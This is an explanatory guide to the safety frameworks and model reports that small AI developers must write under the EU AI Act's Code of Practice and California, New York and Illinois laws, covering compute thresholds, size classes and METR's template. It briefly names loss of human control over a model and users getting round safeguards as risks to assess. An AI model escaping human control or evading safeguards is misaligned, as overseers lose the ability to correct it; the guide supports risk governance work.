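# Template safety frameworks and model reports for small AI developers

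## What safety frameworks and model reports are, and who counts as a small developer

A safety and security framework is a company-wide document that sets out how an AI developer manages the risk that its models contribute to large-scale harm. It covers which dangers the developer looks for, what test results would delay a release, and who makes the decision. A model report covers a single model and gives the tests, the results and the reasons for releasing it. Large AI laboratories developed both kinds of document for their own use, when no law required them to and they had whole teams to do the writing. Some developers now have a legal duty to produce them. In the EU that duty depends on the model, not the number of staff, so a company with a few dozen employees may have to write much the same documents as a company with thousands.

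Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act of 2024. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The usual example is the language model behind a chatbot. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed during training, as a stand-in for capability because compute is easier to measure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold for a general-purpose model as 10^23 FLOP and the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25, a hundred times more. In July 2025 it counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the higher threshold.

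Providers above that line must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET notes that the Act is rather vague about how they should do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, provides the detail. Its safety and security chapter names the Framework and the Model Report as documents. Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers", but its list of 21 full signatories includes much less familiar names such as Pleias, Dweve and Open Hippo alongside Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

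### The Framework and the Model Report

In the Framework, a company makes commitments before it knows how its next model will turn out. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists its contents: the points during development at which the company will run tests, the levels of risk it will accept, the safeguards for each level, a forecast of when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far, and the people responsible. The core of the Framework is a set of risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. At least one tier has to be above the capabilities of every model the company has built so far.

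CSET explains that tiers are fixed early so that a company cannot quietly relax its written limits in the week of a launch. But the company still chooses those limits. The Code sets no common figure for acceptable risk, so two providers can both follow it and accept quite different levels of danger.

In the Model Report, the provider applies those rules to one model. It must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, before releasing the model. The provider first lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm. The list must include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios, gathers evidence, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and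 compares the estimate with the tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The finished report must contain a detailed justification for calling the remaining risk acceptable.

A hypothetical developer with forty staff might write a Framework that sets a cyber tier at the point where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software without expert help. The Framework might also require identity checks and live monitoring for the release of any model that reaches this tier. The company's Model Report would then describe the hacking tests it ran, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, the scores, and how far the model fell short of the tier. For its next model, the company would keep the Framework paragraph, perhaps with a small revision, and write a new Model Report.

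Three further terms recur in both documents. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed set of questions, an attempt by hired attackers to provoke bad behaviour, or an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model's help. A safety mitigation changes what the model does or who can use it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or opening access in stages. A security mitigation protects the model itself against theft and tampering. The difference between the two kinds of mitigation matters for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. According to the Future of Life Institute, the security controls apply only until the developer releases the model publicly or retires it. Safety mitigations must keep working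 after release, on other people's computers, which is much harder.

The main reader of both documents is the regulator. Signatories give the AI Office the full, unredacted Framework and review it at least once a year. Sources differ on what signatories must publish. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, presents publishing summaries as an unconditional requirement. CSET reads the duty as narrow, quoting the condition that it applies "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The quoted wording supports CSET's reading, so a small developer may not find many competitors' full reports to learn from.

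The Code's transparency chapter includes a similar Model Documentation Form, but completing it does not produce a Model Report. The form covers topics such as architecture, training data, licensing and energy use. Signatories fill it in even for models that pose no systemic risk, unless the model is free and open-source.

### From company policy to legal duty

The first safety frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both required stronger safeguards as a model's measured capabilities grew. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that they would publish such frameworks. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the underlying EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.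 The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. In the United States, states introduced legal requirements, starting with California. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and to report on new models before release.

AI Frontiers compares the Framework to those earlier company policies and the Model Report to model cards, the short descriptions developers have long released with their models. The comparison is useful, but the older documents covered less. Papadatos found in July 2025 that no company's framework dealt fully with all four required risks: Anthropic's had nothing on manipulation, for example, and Meta's had nothing on loss of control. Several companies had no framework. A new developer that copied a well-known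 laboratory's policy from that period would have had the same gaps.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states in a recital that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators assume a company that follows the Code obeys the Act. CSET and AI Frontiers both wrote in 2025 that signatories would receive it, which now appears to be wrong. Providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted this one. A small developer that fills in a template modelled on the Code is therefore using a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but has no guarantee that the AI Office will find the content good enough.

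### Small company, small model, trailing model

People call a company small if it has few staff and little revenue, and a model small if it has few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or if its abilities lie well behind the best available. Often only some of these senses apply, and a developer that confuses them can badly misjudge its duties.

Company size, which is measured by staff and accounts, does not determine how capable a company's models are. A team of thirty with a wealthy backer can rent enough computing power to train a very capable model, and some of the world's largest firms release models that run on a phone. In the EU, a low headcount can bring help and simpler procedures. For example, SMEs and SMCs, the size classes defined below, may ask the AI Office for help monitoring a model after release. They are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

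Model size in parameters is only one ingredient of training compute. A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is small enough to run on a good laptop, yet it is several times over the mark for a general-purpose model and roughly a fourteenth of the mark for systemic risk. The same model would need some 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Parameters are a poor guide to danger as well, since developers can train a compact model on the outputs of a much larger one and carry over a good part of its ability.

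How far a developer is behind the frontier depends on other companies' models, so it can change without the developer doing anything. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was among the most capable models of its day. It is still above the 10^25 threshold, even though many newer models outperform it. Papadatos points out that the threshold can change as the technology does, but until it does, a provider can have to produce the full set of documents for a model that nobody would call advanced. Being behind the frontier matters most for the evidence. If others have already released a more capable model and people have had time to observe the results, a developer has more evidence for arguing that a weaker one is acceptable, and under the Code a provider can sometimes shorten its work by making that comparison.

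### The EU's size classes

The EU formally defines only company size. Since July 2026, the AI Act has used existing definitions for two classes, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs). SMCs have outgrown the SME class but face similar trouble with paperwork. The SME limits come from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), and the SMC limits come from the Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

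| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (within SME) | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small (within SME) | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| SME (upper limit) | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| SMC | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

To count as an SME, a company has to meet the staff limit and only one of the two financial limits, which are on turnover and balance sheet. A start-up with 60 staff, €8 million in sales and €300 million of investors' money in the bank is an SME because its staff and turnover are low enough, even though its balance sheet is far over the limit. SMEs therefore include some AI developers with the means to train very large models.

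A company that is small enough on its own can still fail to qualify because of who owns it. If another firm holds 25% or more of the capital or votes, the developer must add a proportional share of that firm's staff and finances to its own. If the other firm has a majority of the votes, the developer must add all of them. A forty-person laboratory in which a cloud company with 20,000 employees holds 30% would count 6,000 extra staff and be neither an SME nor an SMC. Venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors can hold more than 25% without this effect as long as they do not control the company. The SMC rules are more lenient about control by an investment fund and, under certain conditions, leave out the fund's figures altogether, so a fund-controlled start-up could fail to qualify as an SME but still qualify as an SMC. A company generally cannot have either status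 if public bodies control a quarter of its votes, which could affect publicly backed national AI projects.

A company loses its status only after exceeding the limits in two consecutive accounting periods. A new company without approved accounts may use an honest estimate.

In November 2026 the European Parliament approved laws that set higher SMC limits of 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in balance sheet total, but the Council had not yet formally approved them. *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy, lists data protection, capital markets and batteries among the affected fields and does not mention AI. Because the AI Act's definition refers to the 2025 recommendation, the limit of 750 staff appears to still apply to AI developers unless the Commission changes the recommendation.

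### What a template can contain

A template is a reusable document with standard wording and blanks for details specific to the company or the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published one in 2025 called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. It is written as if by a hypothetical developer and closely follows the Code's safety chapter.

A small developer has to write the documents and carry out the work they describe. Writing them involves finding out which topics they must cover, putting those topics in order, choosing terms that match the law, and describing routine procedures such as who approves a new version. The developer must also run the evaluations, build the safeguards, secure the model, pay or persuade outside testers to examine it, and give someone the time and authority to be responsible for the result. A template helps directly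 with the writing because it supplies wording, but it can help with the other work only by showing what needs to be done.

A template can supply more of a Framework than of a Model Report. Most of a Framework consists of rules, and one company's rule about reviewing its procedures every year may suit another company almost unchanged. A Model Report consists largely of results, which no one can supply in advance. Even in a Framework, a copied sentence can commit a company to a lot of work. For example, a company that copies "we run automated evaluations at every doubling of training compute" then has to run those evaluations.

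## Working out which duties apply

A developer needs four facts to work out its legal position: where it offers the model, how much compute went into training, who did the training, and how large the company is. Compute is a better starting point than company size. In the EU, size only adjusts safety duties that compute has already triggered, and in the US states it matters only for models trained with at least ten times the compute that triggers the EU duties. Estimating compute takes a few minutes and will often be enough to show which duties apply.

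### Where the developer offers the model

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A Toronto start-up that lets European businesses download its model for free as part of its commercial activity is a provider under the Act. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU to keep its documents and deal with the AI Office. An open-source licence exempts providers from some ordinary documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

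The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Illinois's law has the same reach, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the New York text, deploying a model means making it available to third parties for use, modification or copying. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can send an unfinished model to outside testers without triggering the duties that come with deployment. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

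An ordinary public release online will usually reach all of these places, so few developers can rely on geography to stay outside the rules.

### Estimating the training compute

Six operations per parameter per training token is a good enough rule of thumb for a first estimate. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

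Take two hypothetical models that each learn from 20 trillion tokens, one with 60 billion active parameters and one with 100 billion:

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and the larger one is above it. With this amount of data, the threshold falls at about 83 billion active parameters. The formula counts only active parameters, which are those the model uses for any one token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so a model advertised as having 600 billion parameters may have only 60 billion active ones.

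A company close to the threshold should count more than its main training run, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under a recital of the AI Act, this includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The 60-billion-parameter model is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, a margin equal to 39% of its main run. Developers can use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the scores. A company could therefore plan a model that is comfortably below the threshold and cross it late in development. Logging the compute used at each stage is an easy precaution.

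Crossing the threshold creates a legal presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models (quoted in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. For a developer well behind the frontier, this could be the most valuable provision in the Act, because a successful argument would remove the need for both the Framework and the Model Report. But the provider must supply the evidence, and the word "exceptionally" suggests the Commission will rarely agree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic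 risk, using criteria such as its number of users, so an estimate of 7.2 × 10^24 is reassuring but not conclusive.

Under the Code, a company must have an approved Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission and at least two weeks before it releases the model. A developer that discovers during training that its model will cross the threshold may have only about six weeks to produce a Framework, which is a good reason to have a draft ready beforehand.

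The US states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. Under the New York and Illinois texts, compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications also counts. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need more than 830 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. The larger of the two example models used about an eighth of that compute.

### What it costs to reach the EU threshold

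Suppose that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. Assume also that training achieves 40% of that speed and that each chip costs $2 an hour. Then:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

The final training run would cost about $14 million and take a little over ten weeks on 4,000 chips. If the chips reach only 30% of peak speed and cost $3 an hour each, the cost doubles to about $28 million. These figures exclude failed attempts, smaller experiments, data and salaries, which can easily cost more than the final run.

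Even so, an SME could pay for such a run. Investors' money does not count as turnover, so a start-up with few sales and a large funding round can still qualify as an SME.

At least one company of roughly this kind has done so. In November 2023, the Californian start-up Inflection AI announced that it had trained its Inflection-2 model on 5,000 H100 chips using about 10^25 FLOP. A few months later the company had around 70 employees, far below the SME limit of 250. It is less clear whether it would have met the EU definition, because large investors' stakes can count against a company.

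It is harder to name an SME or SMC with a model above the threshold in late 2026. The European Commission's list of signatories does not show which companies have one. Full signatories accept all three chapters of the Code, so a company such as Pleias or LINAGORA can be on the list without ever having a model to which the safety chapter applies. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is a better place to check. Outsiders can rarely calculate a model's training compute themselves because developers often keep parameter counts or the size of their training data secret.

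Probably only a handful of small companies, at most, will cross the compute threshold, and those that succeed will tend to outgrow the size limits. But the threshold is fixed, so if the cost of computing continues to fall, more small companies will be able to afford to cross it.

### Who trained or modified the model

Many small AI companies do not train a model from scratch. In the EU, a company that adds an interface, a search tool or its own instructions to another company's model is not the provider of that model. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because it changes the model itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost nearly $6 million on the assumptions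 above. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The one-third threshold is the Commission's indicative test and does not appear in the Act, but small companies can use it as a working rule.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list does not include fine-tuning, and the statute counts compute from later modifications together with the original training run. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that spends 10^22 FLOP adjusting someone else's 10^26 FLOP open model appears to fall outside the law. The Illinois wording is less explicit, so a company planning a major modification to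 a model of that size should get legal advice there.

### What the Code offers SMEs and SMCs

Company size matters in the EU once a model is above the systemic-risk threshold. Samwald and colleagues mention SMEs and SMCs in five places in the safety chapter. The chapter's glossary adopts the AI Act's definitions, so the Act's size limits apply.

| Place in the chapter | What other companies do | Concession for SMEs and SMCs |
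|---|---|---|
| Recital (h) | Follow all the commitments | Simplified compliance "should be possible", possibly including exemptions from some reporting |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release and give independent external evaluators free access | May ask the AI Office for help, which it may provide |
| Commitment 7 | Write a full Model Report | May give less detail, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary |
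| Measure 8.1, oversight | Assign oversight of risk management to a board committee or independent body | May assign it mainly to one member of the supervisory board |
| Measure 8.1, support and monitoring | Assign monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development | Need at least one executive with this task |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | Appoint someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function in support | The supervisory board reviews the company's risk management periodically |
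| Appendix 3.5 | Have independent external evaluators test the model | May ask the AI Office for help, which it may provide |

The recital has the most generous wording but the least effect, because it mentions exemptions from reporting commitments that no commitment or measure in the chapter grants. None of the operative concessions removes the requirement for a Framework or a Model Report, and Commitment 1, which covers the Framework, contains no concession for small companies.

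Small companies also get no extra time to report a serious incident. If a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report to the AI Office. Even a company of a dozen people therefore needs someone who can write that report over a weekend. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

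A company may reduce the detail in its Model Report only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", so it should be able to explain which constraint led to each cut. Measure 10.1 also requires every signatory, regardless of its size or the length of its report, to keep detailed descriptions of its model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release and to give them to the AI Office on request.

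The governance concessions probably save more. A forty-person developer does not need a risk committee or an internal audit department. It can make one board member responsible for oversight and one executive responsible for monitoring, and have the board approve the regular review of the Framework. Under the general rule, the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The sentence for SMEs and SMCs does not repeat this condition, so a technical founder could perhaps do both jobs. Giving the task to someone else would be safer, since the AI Office might not accept a founder's assessment of their own work. A company that adopts these arrangements is presumed to meet Measure 8.1, but it can also meet the measure in other ways.

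The AI Office offers help with some of the most expensive duties, such as external evaluation. An independent external evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk and no financial or managerial dependence on the developer, and the developer must provide enough access, time and computing power for the tests. But the AI Office does not promise money or staff, and a company should not count on either in its budget. An exception open to companies of every size is more dependable. If a developer searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, it may proceed without one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

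Two other exceptions depend on the model rather than the company. A developer has reduced duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted one, and is exempt from the security commitment for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. These exceptions may well help a small developer behind the frontier more than all the SME concessions together.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

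The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, includes many provisions for small companies. Almost all of them concern high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. SMEs and SMCs may use a simplified form for these systems' technical documentation. All SMEs without partner or linked enterprises may use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to microenterprises. If the AI Office sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI systems, SMEs and SMCs will have priority access.

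None of this reduces a company's duties as the provider of a systemic-risk model. The regulation does not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which set the threshold and the providers' duties. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but contains no similar delay for general-purpose models. A founder who has read that the EU has delayed the AI Act could easily assume that the delay covers these models too.

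The regulation affects small model developers that also sell products built on their own models, such as chatbots. The AI Office now supervises most of these products as well as the underlying models. It can inspect company premises and, if it finds that a product breaks the rules, recover the cost of its supervision from the company. A small developer may therefore deal with one regulator for both its model and its product, under different rules for each.

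### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a small company, the fixed amount sets the limit, and the Act does not give small model providers a lower cap. A start-up with €8 million in annual turnover could in theory be fined nearly twice that amount. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a late or incomplete document.

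For SMEs, and since July 2026 for SMCs too, the maximum fine for most breaches involving an AI system is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. For breaches involving a model, it is whichever is higher. An SMC with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million over its chatbot and up to €15 million over the model behind it.

These powers apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must find another way to show that it meets them. The European Commission says that xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. For a small company, devising its own method could easily take more work than following the Code.

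### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws use two tests. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Both thresholds appear in the New York act and in the engrossed, pre-signature text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Latham & Watkins describe the definitions in all three states as materially identical. New York originally defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators replaced this with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

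An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A cloud company with a 30% stake and no control would not count. In the EU, the same stake would add a share of the cloud company's staff and revenue to the developer's figures. A developer could therefore be too large to be an SME or SMC in the EU but still fall below the revenue limit in the United States.

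California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to US public bodies.

A frontier developer below the revenue limit does not have to publish a framework in any of the three states. Before or at the time of releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with seven items:

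- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

This would fit on one page, and the developer can include it in a model card. The law does not require small developers to include test results or a risk assessment. A company that has already prepared a Model Report for the EU will have nearly all the information.

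Small frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, but a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Small developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A small developer that voluntarily publishes its EU Framework could break this rule if it includes a template sentence describing safeguards it does not have.

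The penalty section of the New York State Senate's text applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a small frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report, though the duty to publish still applies. The act also leaves obligations under other laws intact, and a misleading public statement could create liability under those laws.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue count as large and face many more requirements. They must publish a framework, review it every year, and add summaries of their risk assessments to their transparency reports. In all three states, they must also send the authorities regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York also requires a disclosure statement and a contribution to the cost of running the scheme. Only Illinois requires an annual independent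 audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the framework duty also begins in January 2028.

At the prices assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could pay for it, and would then have to give the EU both main documents but each US state only the short report.

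### Duties by type of developer

The table assumes that the developer offers its model in the EU and all three states and follows the Code in the EU.

| Developer | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Builds products on another company's model without retraining it | No duties as a model provider; product rules may apply | Not a frontier developer |
| Trains a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, with some relief for open-source models; no Framework or Model Report unless the Commission designates the model | None under these laws |
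| SME or SMC with a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Framework, Model Report with less detail where necessary, incident reports and lighter governance | None under these laws |
| Larger company with a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Framework, full Model Report, incident reports and full governance | None under these laws |
| Developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $500 million or less | Framework, Model Report and incident reports; concessions only if it is an SME or SMC | Short transparency report and incident reports; no framework |
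| Developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue over $500 million | Framework, full Model Report, incident reports and full governance | Published framework, transparency report with risk summaries and incident reports; annual audit in Illinois from 2028 |

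## Drafting the framework from a template

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists what a Framework must contain in about a page. A developer should read it before opening a template, because templates often include material that the measure does not require. Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting of the safety chapter, ask first for a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including processes it has planned but not yet introduced. They then list more specific contents:

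- the points at which the company will run quick extra tests on a model, and why it chose them
- the risk tiers or other criteria it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why they are suitable
- the safeguards it would need at each tier, in outline
- an estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process
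- who in the company is responsible for assessing and reducing risk
- how the company will update the Framework and approve the new version

Some of these items take one sentence. For example, the company can state that no outsider has a say in its releases, if that is true. The tiers take much longer because the company has to set them for each risk it identifies, choose matching safeguards, and argue that the result is acceptable.

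METR reads the opening request for a high-level description as covering Commitments 2 to 6 of the Code: identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and applying safety and security mitigations. If that is right, the Framework needs to outline each process, and the details of particular tests can go in the Model Report.

### Deadlines and reviews

A company confirms its Framework by getting the approvals its own rules require, which in a small company may mean a board vote. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

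Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and plans to release its model on 7 June. Four weeks from notification is 31 May, but two weeks before release is 24 May, so the deadline is 24 May. If the board approves the Framework on 24 May, the AI Office must have it by 31 May. The first annual review is due by 7 June 2028, because the twelve months run from the release.

A review has two parts. In the first, the company assesses whether its processes still suit its models, given how it expects to develop and sell them over the next twelve months. In the second, it lists every instance since the last review in which it did not follow the Framework, explains why, and plans a remedy if the same thing could happen again. The second part is a good reason to be careful about copying commitments from a template. If a company copies a promise of monthly security tests but runs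 only two a year, it will have to explain ten missed tests for each year.

Some events require an earlier review, such as a material change in how the company develops its models, a serious incident involving a similar model from another company, or the discovery that users can get round a safeguard. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that gives the reasons for the change.

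### What published policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. It breaks them into nine elements and counts how many policies contain each.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model's deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
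| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out the model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Model weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The first four rows are the easiest parts to standardise because nearly every company addresses them and a new developer can follow the usual structure. The last row shows that five of the twelve companies make no clear commitment to drawing out a model's best performance. The Code requires this of every signatory, so a developer that copied one of those five policies would have a gap in its framework.

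The counts measure only whether a policy contains an element, not how demanding that element is. Nine companies have capability thresholds, for example, but the biological weapons thresholds that METR quotes differ enough that the same test result could cross one company's and not another's. Anthropic's threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's compares how much a model helps a novice with how much the tools available in 2021 would. Microsoft has four levels and distinguishes helping a medium-skilled person with a known threat from helping an expert with a new one.

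The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that this variety makes developers' risk estimates hard to compare. It brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to start developing a "gold standard" for risk tiers, but expected that completing it would take further work. Until a standard exists, a small developer can borrow the structure of its thresholds from other companies but has to justify the levels itself.

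Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is probably the closest of the twelve to a typical small developer. In its policy, Magic gives illustrative capability levels and promises detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. That was a sensible start for a small company under a voluntary scheme, but it would not satisfy the Code, which requires measurable tiers in the Framework itself.

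Most of the policies also still had the gaps in risk coverage described earlier. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation as a threat, and only Google DeepMind's list appears to match all four risks the Code requires. The comparison is also becoming outdated, since it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while METR's index of these documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.4. For precedents on a particular clause, a developer can also consult *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares company practices with the Code's safety and security measures.

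### METR's example framework

METR turned this material into an editable document, the *Example Safety and Security Framework*, which has three editions. METR published the first in spring 2025, in English, French and Chinese, and based it on the Third Draft of the Code. It revised the template on 13 August 2025 to follow the final Code, and again on 18 November 2025 to add California's SB 53. The index of company policies lists no later edition.

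The November edition has eight numbered parts:

1. Risk assessment and mitigation process
2. Safety and security mitigations
3. Standards for model evaluations
4. Post-market monitoring
5. Safety and security model reports
6. Risk responsibility
7. Transparency
8. Updating this framework

The template's most useful feature for a small developer is a key showing where each passage comes from. METR marks text from the specific items in Measure 1.1 or from the AI Act, text that answers the general request for a high-level description, text from SB 53, and text with no direct source in any of these. The last category includes example methods, best practices, and procedures for Model Reports, governance and incident reporting. The Code requires the company to have these procedures but does not clearly require it to describe them in the Framework.

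A developer can use the key to shorten the document. California does not require small companies to have a framework, so they can delete most of the SB 53 text. They should then review the text that has no direct source and keep only the commitments they intend to meet. These cuts also leave fewer commitments to check at the annual review.

The template is in the public domain under a Creative Commons Zero licence, so a company can copy it, alter it and use it commercially without asking METR or giving credit.

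METR's warnings about the template have become stronger over time. In the first edition, METR noted that nobody had reviewed the template for legal compliance with the Code. In August it cautioned that the text might not fully adhere to the Code. In the November edition it wrote, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". METR adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template if the regulations did not exist.

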